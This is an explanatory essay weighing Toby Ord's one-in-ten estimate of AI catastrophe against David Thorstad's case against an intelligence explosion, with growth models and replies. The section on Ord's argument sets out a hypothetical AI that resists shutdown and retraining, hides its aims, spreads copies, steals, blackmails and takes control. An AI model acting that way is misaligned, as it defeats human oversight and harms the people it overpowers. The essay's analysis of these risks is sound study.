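# David Thorstad's case against the singularity and Toby Ord's one-in-ten estimate of AI catastrophe

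## What Ord estimated and how he argued for it

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that AI systems will drive humanity extinct or permanently ruin its prospects. In his March 2020 book *The Precipice: Existential Risk and the Future of Humanity*, Toby Ord, a moral philosopher at Oxford University, estimated a chance of about one in ten that unaligned AI will cause an existential catastrophe within the next hundred years. The philosopher David Thorstad argues that leading estimates of existential risk are too high, and that there is little support for the idea that machine intelligence will grow explosively by improving itself. How much his objection weakens Ord's estimate depends on how Ord reached it.

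Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Extinction is the obvious case, but in the Future of Life Institute's *The Precipice* (2020), a podcast episode about his book, he also included a collapse of civilization from which people never recover and a dystopia they cannot escape. A future in which billions of people live on but have permanently lost control of what happens to them would therefore count, and this is mostly what Ord has in mind with AI. He told Wiblin, Koehler and Harris in *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (2020) that he was not claiming AI would kill everyone.

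Unaligned AI is an AI system whose goals differ from what people want in ways that matter. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds human ability across almost all intellectual tasks. Ord is interested in the subject in large part because of longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. But his estimate does not depend on longtermism, which is a claim about what matters, and a person could reject it and still think one in ten is about right.

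### The figure and its status

The AI estimate is one entry in a table that covers every major risk in the book. Ord went through most of the entries with Wiblin and colleagues. The forum post *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* reviews the table and includes the others.

| Source of catastrophe | Ord's estimate for the next hundred years |
|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 |
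| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unforeseen human-caused risks | 1 in 30 |
| Other human-caused risks | 1 in 50 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| Naturally arising pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| Supervolcanic eruption | 1 in 10,000 |
| Asteroid or comet impact | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Stellar explosion | 1 in 1,000,000,000 |
| All risks together | 1 in 6 |

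AI accounts for roughly ten of the seventeen percentage points in Ord's overall estimate, as *Critical Review of The Precipice* notes. An argument that sharply reduced the AI figure would remove most of that estimate.

Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that the numbers in his table are his own subjective estimates. For asteroids he could use astronomers' counts, but nothing comparable exists for AI. He gave numbers because a phrase like "serious risk" could mean one in a million or one in ten. He did not expect the book's arguments to compel any reader to accept the same figures. In the table's caption, he warns that each estimate could easily be three times higher or lower, which for AI means about 3% to 30%. The reviewer in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* found even that range surprisingly confident for such a topic.

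Ord's estimates also assume that people will take some precautions. If humanity kept mostly ignoring these risks, he would put the total risk for the century at about one in three. He expects warning signs and near misses to prompt enough effort to halve it. So a critic cannot lower the one-in-ten estimate merely by pointing out that people will take precautions.

### The arithmetic

In the book Ord starts, "very roughly", from what he takes to be the overall view of experts: something like a one in two chance that AI agents able to outperform humans at almost every task will arrive in the coming century. He completed the calculation in the interview with Wiblin and colleagues. There is about a 50% chance that people create something more intelligent than humanity this century, he said, and if they do, about an 80% chance that humanity comes through the transition still in charge of its future.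 That leaves a 20% chance of catastrophe given AGI:

P(catastrophe) = P(AGI) × P(catastrophe given AGI) = 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1

Ord gave stronger evidence for the 50% input than for the 20%. For the 50%, he cited the typical view of AI experts, surveys of the public that give a similar answer, and his own knowledge of the field (his first degree was in computer science). For the 20%, he mainly cited the views of people trying to align AI with human values, who find the work extremely difficult and are not very hopeful. Their views give a reason to worry, but they do not favour 20% over, say, 5%.

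Ord more or less concedes this. He told the interviewers that a total risk of 2% would be "just not all that different" from his own number, because in such an uncertain area a little evidence can change a person's estimate by a factor of five. If the chance of AGI stays at one half, a 2% total means a 4% chance of catastrophe given AGI. In the book, he is similarly untroubled by a sceptic who puts the risk at one in 100, because he thinks a risk of either size should be a global priority.

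Ord resists the demand that so large a claim start with a tiny probability until somebody proves it. He describes his approach as ordinary Bayesian reasoning, in which a person begins with a rough probability and revises it as evidence comes in. He thinks a reasonable starting probability that people would lose control after AGI lies somewhere between 5% and 95%. His one-in-ten estimate is an average over a broad range, and he accepts that new evidence could change estimates of big, uncertain risks the most. A critic who thinks that extraordinary claims must start with a probability close to zero will disagree with Ord before they discuss how AI works.

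### From AGI to loss of control

The forum post *The best way so far to explain AI risk* reprints the book's thirteen-page section on AI. Ord published a shorter version in the magazine Nautilus as *Superintelligent, Amoral, and Out of Control* (2020). He calls the AI case "the most speculative case for a major risk in this book". He adds that a speculative case for a large risk can matter more than a solid case for a minute risk, such as that from asteroids.

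Ord begins by arguing that AGI is plausible. His main example is AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that in 2017 taught itself chess from scratch, surpassing the best humans and the best earlier programs, and then did the same with Go using the same algorithm. The algorithm's generality impressed him more than its skill. AlphaZero and a survey of researchers persuaded him that AGI was more likely than not within a century.

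Ord then asks why humans, and not chimpanzees or blackbirds, decide what happens on Earth. His answer is intelligence, including the ability to communicate and work together. He argues that if people built systems that surpassed them in almost every domain, they would give up that advantage, and without a very good plan they should expect to lose control too.

One plan might be to build systems that share human goals or always obey. Ord explains why this is hard using the example of reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding some actions and not others. Designers can hand-write the reward function, the rule for what earns reward, or the system can infer it from watching people. For example, an AI agent might watch an expert fly a drone and infer that crashing is bad. Ord argues that neither method comes close to capturing human values. These values are too complex to write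 down, nobody yet knows how to infer them fully from behaviour, and people disagree with one another and change their minds. Any near-term attempt would produce a flawed copy, and the flaws would matter more in more capable systems. Some developers might make little effort to capture human values because they are pursuing profit or military victory.

Switching off a bad system, the obvious remedy, might not work. A system that has been shut down collects no more reward, so a sufficiently intelligent reward-maximizer has a reason to prevent shutdown. For the same reason, it would resist changes to its reward function and gather computers, money and human helpers. This is an instance of instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue the same means, such as resources and power. Since people would predictably try to stop the system, it would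 also have reason to conceal what it was doing until they no longer could.

Sceptics sometimes reply that a machine clever enough to take over the world would notice that nobody wanted it to. Ord agrees, but argues that researchers do not know how to build a system that would then correct its goals instead of working around the people who object.

This part of the argument concerns agents, which are systems that pursue goals in the world. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that he would be much less worried if advanced AI only answered questions and nobody could or would turn it into an agent.

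Ord thinks films have misled people into expecting that an AI system would need robots to take power. Hitler, Stalin and Genghis Khan gained control of much of the world by using words to get other people to fight for them. As an illustration, Ord describes a system that gets onto the internet and hides thousands of copies of itself on poorly secured machines. It takes over millions more computers, steals money through them, and pays, blackmails or persuades people to help. By then it has the power of a well-resourced criminal network and is much harder to destroy. Human hackers and criminals have already done each of these things. There is no such precedent for the last stage, going from criminal network to world power, and Ord admits that it is more speculative.

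Ord argues that people would build something so dangerous because researchers will disagree about the danger, and those who think it small will go ahead. Even a developer who put the risk at 10% might accept it in return for most of the benefits, and states that fear falling behind have similar incentives.

### The 2016 survey

Ord relied on one survey both for his timeline and to answer the charge that only outsiders worried about AI. For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues contacted 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences, and 352 of them (21%) replied. On average, the respondents gave a 50% chance that within 45 years, by 2061, machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Half of them gave at least a 5% chance that the long-run result would be "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)".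 Ord wondered in how many other fields the typical leading researcher would say this about the field's ultimate goal.

The survey supports some parts of Ord's case more firmly than others. When Grace and colleagues asked a subset of the researchers when all occupations would be automated, a logically similar question, the 50% date was later, at 122 years. Ord's estimate of one in two over a century is closer to this answer than to the earlier date, so he did not just pick the more alarming result. He also reported that 70% agreed with an argument for AI risk by Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. That 70% includes 31% who thought the argument pointed to only a "moderately important" problem, and 63% of respondents rated work on it as less valuable than work on other problems in the field.

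Grace and colleagues asked researchers what would follow from human-level machines, not how likely such machines were. Their median of 5% for an "extremely bad" outcome should therefore be compared with the 20% in Ord's calculation, which is four times as high. Replacing the 20% with 5% gives 0.5 × 0.05, or 2.5%. "Extremely bad" may not mean exactly the same thing as "existential catastrophe", but the survey supports Ord's claim that the worry was not a fringe one better than it supports his number.

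The same researchers doubted that AI would suddenly pull far ahead of humans. Their median estimate was a 10% chance that machines would become vastly better than humans at all tasks within two years of reaching human level. Half thought the argument for an intelligence explosion, a period of accelerating growth driven by AI improving itself, was probably wrong, and 29% thought it was probably right. The published totals do not show whether those who dismissed an explosion also saw little danger.

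In the 2023 survey behind *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the median probability given to an extremely bad outcome was again 5%. The mean was 9%, and 38% of respondents gave it at least a 10% chance. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development.

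### Where self-improvement comes in

Recursive self-improvement means AI systems improving AI systems, so that each generation is better at producing the next. Twice in the thirteen pages, Ord briefly mentions AI improving its own intelligence.

One mention comes at the last stage of the takeover story, where a system with the reach of a criminal network has to become a world power. Ord lists five ways it might do so:

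- running millions or billions of cooperating copies of itself on most of the world's computers
- using stolen computing power to raise its own intelligence far beyond the human level
- inventing new weapons or economic technologies
- manipulating the leaders of major powers
- getting the humans under its control to cripple everyone else with weapons of mass destruction

Any one of these might be enough. They are not fully independent, since a system that had made itself far more intelligent would presumably find it easier to invent weapons, but four of the five do not require self-improvement.

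Ord also mentions self-improvement when he urges people to start work early, partly because preparation may take decades and progress may come suddenly. Sudden progress could follow from an unpredictable research breakthrough, or from quickly scaling up the first intelligent systems by running them on thousands of times as much hardware or letting them improve themselves. He treats self-improvement here as a reason to start early rather than as the source of AGI's danger.

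The calculation Ord gave Wiblin and colleagues does not mention self-improvement. His argument does assume a wide gap in ability at one point, where he writes that humanity should not expect to win a conflict with systems far more intelligent than itself. He does not say how this gap would arise. An intelligence explosion would produce it quickly, but years of ordinary research might also produce it.

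Ord also names two dangers that don't require sudden growth. People might gradually hand over power to AI systems until inhuman values shape most of the future, or they might deliberately misuse very powerful systems. He finds a seizure of control more plausible than either, but notes that experts disagree about which danger is greatest. It is unclear whether the one in ten includes these two dangers. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* points out that Ord never says exactly what "unaligned AI" covers, and the reviewer could not tell whether the estimate was for all of these dangers or only some. In the interview, Ord spoke of a 20% chance of not coming through the transition in charge of the future. That wording could cover a gradual handover, but it fits misuse less well, because some people would still be in charge.

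## Thorstad's case against rapid self-improvement

Self-improving AI plays a small part in Ord's argument, but other writers see it as the main reason to expect machines far more intelligent than people. The statistician I. J. Good set out the basic idea in 1965. Designing machines is an intellectual task, so a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual task could design a better machine than people can, and that machine could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion".

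Thorstad (2024) argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that the evidence for such an explosion is weak. He mainly criticizes the extended defenses of the idea by the philosophers David Chalmers, in *The Singularity* (2010), and Nick Bostrom, in the chapter *The Kinetics of an Intelligence Explosion* of *Superintelligence* (2014). Thorstad cites *The Precipice* only in passing and does not discuss Ord's one-in-ten estimate, so any conclusion about that estimate is an inference from his work.

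### The singularity hypothesis

Thorstad breaks the singularity hypothesis into three parts. The first is a quantity, the general intelligence of AI systems that improve themselves. The second is the claim that this quantity will grow at an accelerating rate for a sustained period. The third is the claim that the growth will continue until there is a break in human history, after which systems orders of magnitude more intelligent than people will control humanity's future.

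"Accelerating" growth can be exponential or hyperbolic. In exponential growth, the percentage rate stays the same, so something that doubles every two years adds more each year than the year before. This can be too slow for an explosion. At 2% a year, a thousandfold increase takes almost 350 years, and even with a doubling every two years it takes twenty. Most defenders of the hypothesis have had hyperbolic growth in mind, in which the percentage rate keeps rising and the curve reaches infinity at a finite date.

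The growth in intelligence also has to last. In 1960, researchers fitted a hyperbolic curve to world population that reached infinity in 2026. The population in 2026 is about eight billion, and in 2019 the United Nations projected that it would level off at around 11 billion by 2100. Intelligence would have to keep accelerating for much longer than population did to reach superintelligence, which Chalmers defines as at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. Other defenders of the singularity hypothesis set a minimum of 100 to 1,000 times the human level.

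Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent idea that applies to machines, and that AI may approach the human level. Other sceptics deny one or the other, but he notes that many AI researchers disagree with them, and he wants an objection that does not depend on winning that dispute. His paper concerns what happens after AGI arrives, so it gives no direct reason to lower Ord's 50% chance of AGI this century.

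### Five reasons for doubt

Thorstad starts with the burden of proof. He thinks that explosive growth across many orders of magnitude has a low prior probability, so the claim that it will happen needs strong evidence. Showing that it is physically possible, or that a few considerations point towards it, is not enough. Bostrom agrees that the claim is unusual, writing that so fast a transition "lacks precedent outside myth and religion". A person could accept both Thorstad's low starting probability and Ord's starting range of 5% to 95%, because Thorstad's is for an intelligence explosion and Ord's is for people losing control after AGI.

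Thorstad's most fully developed evidence is that good ideas get harder to find. Research productivity, the progress made per unit of research effort, tends to fall as a field uses up its easy discoveries. He compares this to fishing in a pond without putting anything back. In the 1950s, each billion inflation-adjusted dollars of drug research produced more than 40 drugs approved by American regulators. By the 2000s, it produced less than one. Developed countries raised their spending on agricultural research by over 60% between 1971 and 1991, while growth in crop yields fell by 15%.

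Computer chips are a closer comparison to AI. Under Moore's law, the number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated that the research productivity behind this trend fell by a factor of 18 between 1971 and 2014, because keeping up the pace took about 18 times as much research effort.

Although this evidence is about human researchers, Thorstad thinks the decline in productivity would affect AI systems too. He accepts that they would cope better with one cause, the growing amount researchers must learn before they can add anything new. But he thinks the main cause lies in the problems themselves, because the easiest discoveries are made first, whoever does the research. Even a small fall in productivity would compound over many rounds of self-improvement.

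This argument leaves open whether growth would slow. In the chip example, transistor counts kept doubling for four decades despite falling productivity, because research effort grew fast enough to make up for it. AI systems that do research would add to the effort as they improved. Growth would slow only if productivity fell faster than effort rose.

Progress can also stall because of one step that nobody can speed up. Thorstad takes an example from the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues. Suppose engineers can speed up the processes that take nine-tenths of a program's running time, but not the remaining tenth. If they make the nine-tenths *s* times faster, the program as a whole speeds up by a factor of

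1 / (0.1 + 0.9/*s*)

When *s* is 10, the program runs about five times faster. It never runs more than ten times faster, however large *s* becomes. A thousandfold gain would require speeding up at least 99.9% of the work. In AI development, the slow steps might include mining materials, building chip factories and generating power, and Thorstad finds it implausible that all of these will become thousands of times more efficient overnight. The arithmetic is certain, but he has less evidence about how much of AI research would be hard to speed up. On software, he says only that there is little room for improvement if today's algorithms are already close to the best possible.

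Thorstad also uses chips in his argument from physical limits. Transistors in the best circuits are only about ten times as wide as an atom, engineers can push only so much energy through a circuit before it overheats, and new factories cost billions of dollars. He expects any route to better AI to run into similar obstacles. Chalmers and Bostrom accept that physics will eventually stop the growth, but they think it could go a long way first. Chalmers sees little reason to believe that human brains are near the limit of what physics allows, and he expects foreseeable energy supplies to be enough for many generations of AI. The end of Moore's law does not show that they are wrong, because it concerns only one way of making computers faster.

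Finally, Thorstad argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power. Between 1972 and 2022, the number of transistors in the best circuits rose from 3,500 to 114 billion. If intelligence had grown in proportion, computers would have become about 33 million times more intelligent, which he expects many readers to find implausible. He also cites work by Neil Thompson and colleagues on chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of underground oil reservoirs. In each case, the computing power used grew exponentially while performance improved roughly in a straight line. If intelligence behaves the same way, making it grow exponentially would take extraordinary growth in computing power. For example, if every tenfold increase in computing power adds one point to a score, raising the score from 10 to 20 takes ten billion times as much computing power.

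How slow this progress looks depends on the scale. Chess and Go programs are rated on the Elo scale, where a given lead in points always means the same odds of winning. If a program gains 400 points every decade, its rating rises linearly, but its odds against an unchanging opponent grow tenfold each decade. Chalmers had already pointed out that an argument for an explosion that works on one intelligence scale will almost certainly fail on another, such as a logarithmic one. Thorstad answers that defenders of the hypothesis should name a measure that has grown exponentially and explain why growth in that measure would give AI systems the predicted powers.

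### Chalmers and the example of Turing

Chalmers bases his argument on what he calls a proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always bring proportional increases in skill at designing intelligent systems. If each generation of AI is 10% more intelligent than the last, intelligence increases a hundredfold within 49 generations. But if a 10% gain leads to a 5% gain, then a 2.5% gain, and so on, the total gain never exceeds about 21%. Chalmers himself uses these shrinking percentages to show how his argument could fail, and he calls diminishing returns perhaps the most serious structural obstacle to an intelligence explosion.

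He defends the thesis briefly, suggesting that a 10% increase in the relevant abilities would, if anything, lead to breakthroughs worth much more than 10%. He compares Alan Turing, the computing pioneer, with an average person, and says that a relatively small difference in design ability seems to have made the difference between a computer and nothing of importance.

Thorstad objects that a single example cannot support a claim about sustained growth. The example also comes from the early days of computing, when the easy discoveries had not yet been made, so a sceptic can agree that returns were high then and still expect them to fall. It also conflates intelligence with the ability to design intelligent machines, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but much worse at designing computers. Restating the thesis purely in terms of design ability does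 not help, because it is not obvious that Turing's machines could design anything, or that the gap between Turing and an average person was small.

Earlier critics had mostly missed this weakness. The AI researcher Drew McDermott objected that a series of ever-smaller gains would approach a limit. Chalmers answered in his reply to commentators, also called *The Singularity*, that his argument assumes a minimum gain for each generation, so a critic has to show why gains of that size would stop. Thorstad tries to show this with evidence on research productivity.

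The Turing example is as weak as Thorstad says, but Chalmers was defending a more modest claim than the one Thorstad attacks. He said only that there was a prima facie case for an intelligence explosion. He allowed the step from slightly superhuman AI to superintelligence to take decades, and he noted that the proportionality thesis has to hold only for enough generations to reach superintelligence. He also had a fallback argument, which Thorstad does not discuss, that a limited gain in intelligence combined with a large gain in speed would have some of the same effects.

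### Bostrom's equation

Bostrom offers a more detailed case, built around a simple equation:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the design effort, weighted by quality, that goes into improving a system. Recalcitrance is the effort needed to raise the system's intelligence by one unit. At first, nearly all the effort comes from people. After a point that Bostrom calls the crossover, most of it comes from the system itself, so each gain in intelligence increases the effort that goes into the next one.

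Bostrom gives several reasons why recalcitrance might be low around the human level. If the first human-level AI is a computer copy of a human brain, programmers might quickly find ways to streamline it. A system that understood text as well as a ten-year-old, but read at enormous speed, could absorb the Library of Congress within weeks. The owners of a successful system could also run it on more computers. Thorstad finds all of this plausible, but sees no reason to think the gains would be large enough, or last long enough, to produce an explosion. The library example looks weaker now than it did in 2014, because it assumes a system that reaches human level before it has read much, and developers now train language models on huge collections of text from the start.

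Bostrom also makes two more dramatic suggestions. A single missing insight might be holding AI back, and finding it would take a system from below the human level to far above it. Or a system's general reasoning might improve unnoticed until it overtook the system's specialized methods, and overall performance would then rise sharply. Thorstad thinks both suggestions merely restate the hope for an explosion without giving evidence for it. This is a little harsh, because Bostrom presented them as ways recalcitrance *could* be low and admitted that nobody yet knows how it will change around the human level. He thought a takeoff lasting minutes to years was more likely than one lasting decades or centuries, but did not rule out the slower kind.

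### How much depends on recalcitrance

Bostrom illustrates the equation with an example that starts at the crossover. Let human effort stay fixed at 1, and let the system's own effort equal its intelligence, *I*, which also starts at 1. Bostrom supposes that constant human effort had been doubling the system's intelligence every 18 months. For that to happen, recalcitrance must fall as intelligence rises, in proportion to 1/*I*. The equation becomes

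d*I*/d*t* = *kI*(1 + *I*), where *k* = ln 2 / 18, or about 0.0385 per month

and its solution, with *t* in months, is

*I* = 2^(*t*/18) / (2 − 2^(*t*/18))

Intelligence doubles in 7.5 months and increases a thousandfold within 17.9 months. At month 18 the denominator is zero, and intelligence is infinite. Bostrom gives the same results in his book, including the singularity at month 18. He adds that physical limits would intervene before then, and that the example is only an illustration.

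The table shows what happens under different assumptions about recalcitrance when everything else stays the same, including the initial speed of growth. Bostrom gives figures only for the top row; the others follow from the same equation.

| How recalcitrance changes as *I* rises | Type of growth | Time for *I* to go from 1 to 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Falls as 1/*I* | Hyperbolic (infinite at 18 months) | Just under 18 months |
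| Falls as 1/√*I* | Hyperbolic (infinite at 41 months) | 39 months |
| Stays constant | Exponential | 13.5 years |
| Rises as √*I* | Slower than exponential | About 130 years |
| Rises as *I* | Close to linear | About 2,150 years |

Benthall (2017), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, also worked out the case in the bottom row and found that growth settles to a steady rate, with no explosion. Bostrom does mention the possibility that recalcitrance rises with intelligence, although Benthall wrote that he does not. Bostrom thinks a fast takeoff could still happen if effort grew quickly enough. Judging by the table, effort would have to grow faster than intelligence. Even when recalcitrance rises only as the square root of intelligence, effort that grows in proportion to intelligence is too little for exponential growth.

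The starting speed matters too. If *k* were a hundred times larger, every time in the table would be a hundred times shorter, and even the time in the bottom row would be only about 21 years. Bostrom thinks intelligence might double in seconds if improvement happened at electronic speeds. So someone who doubts a fast takeoff has to dispute both the starting speed and how recalcitrance changes.

### What the history of computing supports

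Bostrom's evidence for falling recalcitrance is that a doubling every 18 months roughly matches Moore's law combined with progress in software. Thorstad replies that chipmakers had to increase their effort 18-fold to sustain Moore's law, and that doubling the number of transistors does not double a computer's intelligence. He concludes that recalcitrance has been rising, in which case Bostrom's equation would not produce even exponential growth. Bostrom had partly anticipated the point about effort. He concedes in a note that Moore's law alone looks slower after allowing for rising inputs, but suggests that software progress may make up the difference.

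The 18-fold figure supports Thorstad's case less than he suggests. It measures the effort needed to double the number of transistors, whereas recalcitrance in Bostrom's equation is the effort needed to add one unit. With a doubling every two years, transistor counts rose about three-million-fold between 1971 and 2014. By 2014, each doubling took 18 times as much effort but added about three million times as many transistors, so the effort per added transistor had fallen by a factor of more than 100,000. If intelligence had grown in proportion to transistor counts, recalcitrance would have fallen almost as fast as Bostrom assumed. Bostrom's example would still end in an explosion, after about two years instead of 18 months.

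Thorstad's conclusion therefore depends on his claim that intelligence grows much more slowly than hardware. If each doubling of transistors adds a fixed number of points of intelligence, as the chess and Go ratings suggest, then the effort needed for each point has risen 18-fold, and the historical record doesn't support an intelligence explosion. But measuring intelligence on a different scale also changes how much design effort each extra point contributes, a relationship Bostrom assumed to be one for one. Neither philosopher has data on that relationship, and without such data we can't tell from Moore's law whether AI self-improvement would speed up or slow down.

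### The strength of the conclusion

Thorstad argues that the reasons for doubting an intelligence explosion place a burden of proof on defenders of the hypothesis, and that Chalmers and Bostrom have not met it. Until somebody does, he thinks substantial confidence in the hypothesis would be inappropriate, though he does not claim that an intelligence explosion is impossible. His wording became more cautious over time. In the 2022 working paper, *Against the singularity hypothesis*, he called the growth assumptions "implausible" and recommended "very low credence" in the hypothesis. In the published version, he called them "undersupported" and recommended "low credence".

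Thorstad never gives a number for how unlikely he thinks a singularity is, so nobody can use his conclusion directly in a calculation like Ord's. His conclusion also applies only to sustained growth that takes AI orders of magnitude beyond people. He allows that falling research productivity may not be a severe obstacle to research that goes only a little beyond current knowledge. His argument would therefore be consistent with a shorter burst of self-improvement that takes AI clearly, but not orders of magnitude, past people. He also acknowledges that some newer arguments for AI risk do not rely on a singularity.

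## Replies and evidence on how fast AI can improve itself

The philosopher Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Tom Davidson, a researcher at the think tank Forethought, answer the sceptics in *Rebooting the singularity*. Kirk-Giannini (2025) wrote when announcing the paper in July that there are more good arguments for the singularity hypothesis, and fewer good arguments against it, than many philosophers assume. About half the paper is philosophical, and the other half concerns data on AI research.

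### A weaker hypothesis

Kirk-Giannini and Davidson start from a looser definition than Thorstad's: a period of rapid technological progress that begins once AI systems can contribute to AI research. They then separate a strong version of the hypothesis, which requires the kind of growth that Thorstad doubts, from a weak one. The weak version requires only a burst of fast progress, which might fade long before machines were orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. They argue that the weak version has better arguments behind it, faces weaker objections, and is nearly as worrying for AI safety.

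A one-time speedup in AI research is nearly as worrying as a continuing one, because much of the danger comes from how little time people would have to react. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) gives the example of AI that makes AI research ten times faster and then never speeds it up again. Each year would bring a decade's worth of progress. AI capabilities would probably advance faster than safety research and society's ability to respond. Each new model would be a bigger jump from the last, so people would have less chance to learn from the harm done by moderately powerful systems. A company a few months ahead of its rivals would have a much larger lead in ability, making it more likely that one developer becomes dominant.

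*Rebooting the singularity* therefore changes the question more than it refutes Thorstad. A sceptic can accept that AI will make research faster and still deny that it will keep getting faster. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* also distinguishes the initial speed-up, when AI takes over the research, from any later acceleration. Most of Thorstad's evidence concerns the later acceleration. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* takes a middle position, judging the most extreme scenarios highly improbable but rapid changes that matter for safety credible.

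### Why diminishing returns do not settle the matter

Kirk-Giannini and Davidson defend the strong version with a growth model adapted from economics. Ord traces models of this kind to a 1995 model by the economist Charles Jones, in which progress depends on the number of researchers and on how much of the easier work earlier researchers have already done. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, an algorithm that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. A better drug or strain of wheat does not add researchers in this way.

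In a simple version of the model, *A* is the capability of AI systems, measured by their efficiency, and

growth rate of *A* = *k* × *A*^(*s* − *b*)

Here *b* measures how fast ideas get harder to find, *s* measures how strongly better AI adds to research effort, and *k* sets the initial speed. If *b* is 1, the yearly percentage progress of a fixed-size research team halves each time *A* doubles. The table keeps *b* at 1 and varies only *s*.

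| Value of *s* | Each doubling of *A*, compared with the one before | Time for a thousandfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 13% shorter | 5.8 times the first doubling time |
| 1.0 | Same length | 10 times the first doubling time |
| 0.8 | 15% longer | 20 times the first doubling time |

Ideas get harder to find at the same rate in all three rows, but growth still accelerates in the top row because the AI systems add research effort faster than the problems get harder. Thorstad's figures on drugs, crops and chips are evidence that *b* is greater than zero, which hardly anyone disputes. To show that growth would slow down, he would also need evidence that *s* is smaller than *b*.

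The first doubling time matters as well. If it were three months, the thousandfold gain would take about 17 months in the top row and five years in the bottom one. Even with growth slowing, a thousandfold gain in five years would be very fast by historical standards and would fit the weak version of the hypothesis.

A thousandfold rise in *A* means that the same chips can do a thousand times as much work of the same quality, not that the AI is a thousand times as intelligent. Ord suggests calling this a "labour explosion". He thinks the model gives something like a lower bound, because AI researchers could also work on making their successors more intelligent. But Thorstad's definition concerns intelligence itself, and the model does not estimate how much more intelligent a thousand times as many AI researchers could make the next system.

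### Estimates of the returns to research

According to Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, if AI does all the research and computing power stays constant, growth is hyperbolic when the returns to research effort (*s* divided by *b* in the notation above) are greater than 1. Kirk-Giannini and Davidson took estimates of this ratio from a 2024 survey by Ege Erdil and colleagues, who studied several kinds of software.

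When Kirk-Giannini asked for comments online, a reader found mistakes in the quoted figures. The paper gave the low end of one 90% range as 0.082 instead of 0.82. It also gave the returns in linear programming, a standard optimization method, as 1.51, while the reader found a central estimate of 1.077. Kirk-Giannini acknowledged the misplaced decimal point and a second error, which was using 1.58 from the survey's more complicated statistical model when he had meant to use 1.66 from a simpler calculation. The reader also asked whether estimates from the complicated model could be used in the paper's own model, which has fewer terms. Kirk-Giannini replied that he was a little suspicious of the complicated model and preferred the simple calculation because it depended less on modelling choices.

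The corrections do not overturn the paper's conclusion, but the corrected estimates range from 0.82 to 2.42 and so settle little. With *b* at 1, a thousandfold gain would take about 19 times as long as the first doubling at the low end of that range and 1.6 times as long at the high end. The estimates also come from ordinary software written by people, and returns may differ when AI systems improve AI. Ord adds that measurements over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion, since returns may change later. He thinks the outcome would be extremely hard to predict if the measured value is close to the threshold.

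### Whether copies count as new researchers

Kirk-Giannini and Davidson assume by default that doubling the effective computing power available to run AI researchers doubles the research effort. One critic objected that AI does not seem to work like this. In OpenAI's results, each equal gain in accuracy required multiplying the computing power. Two identical copies of an AI system also lack the different training and ideas that two human researchers bring to a problem.

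Kirk-Giannini replied that the results on single-task accuracy are a poor comparison because a company would use the copies to work on many tasks at once. He then imagined duplicating Ava, a talented researcher at a leading lab. The copies would start with the same ideas but could retrain and develop new ones, as engineers do now. A company that hired more people instead would eventually have to take candidates weaker than Ava.

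The critic accepted that a few Avas might produce proportionally more, but expected each additional copy to add less. A company staffed only by Avas would have all of her blind spots and nobody to challenge them. The critic suggested that asking five copies of ChatGPT for research ideas would not produce ideas five times as good.

A modest penalty for duplication could change the result. Suppose *s* would be 1.2 if copies were as useful as new researchers, but research effort rises only as the number of copies to the power 0.8. Then *s* falls to 0.96, and growth slows down instead of accelerating. Developers might reduce the penalty by training copies differently or running several kinds of model. But Kirk-Giannini's reply does not show that the penalty is zero, and the strong version of the hypothesis may hold only if the penalty is small.

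### Computing power as the bottleneck

A more serious objection is that AI researchers need experiments as well as ideas. Testing a new training method usually requires training a model, which takes time and scarce chips. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that a feedback loop in software alone might overcome diminishing returns, but acknowledges that many researchers expect physical processes to hold it back.

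How much limited computing power would slow AI's self-improvement depends on how well extra AI labour can replace it. Suppose a lab suddenly has a thousand times as much AI labour and the same number of chips. If labour can easily stand in for experiments, research effort might be the ordinary average of the two inputs and rise about 500-fold. If substitution is harder, effort might be their geometric mean and rise about 32-fold. If it is harder still, effort might be their harmonic mean and not quite double. In that last case, more AI researchers soon add almost nothing, *s* falls towards zero, and growth in *A* becomes roughly linear when *b* is 1.

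Past progress does not show which case is right, because labs added people and chips at the same time. By rough estimates, algorithms have improved three- to fourfold a year, while research labour has grown about 1.6-fold a year and computing power about fourfold. If most of the improvement came from the extra chips, adding many AI researchers without more chips would achieve much less than the growth model predicts.

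Defenders of a software explosion can reply that better algorithms also reduce the computing power each experiment needs. If that falls as fast as the computing power needed to run an AI researcher, a fixed stock of chips supports more of both, and the bottleneck largely disappears. This reply works if small experiments are a reliable guide to large models, but much less well if researchers have to test ideas at the scale of the biggest models and that scale keeps growing.

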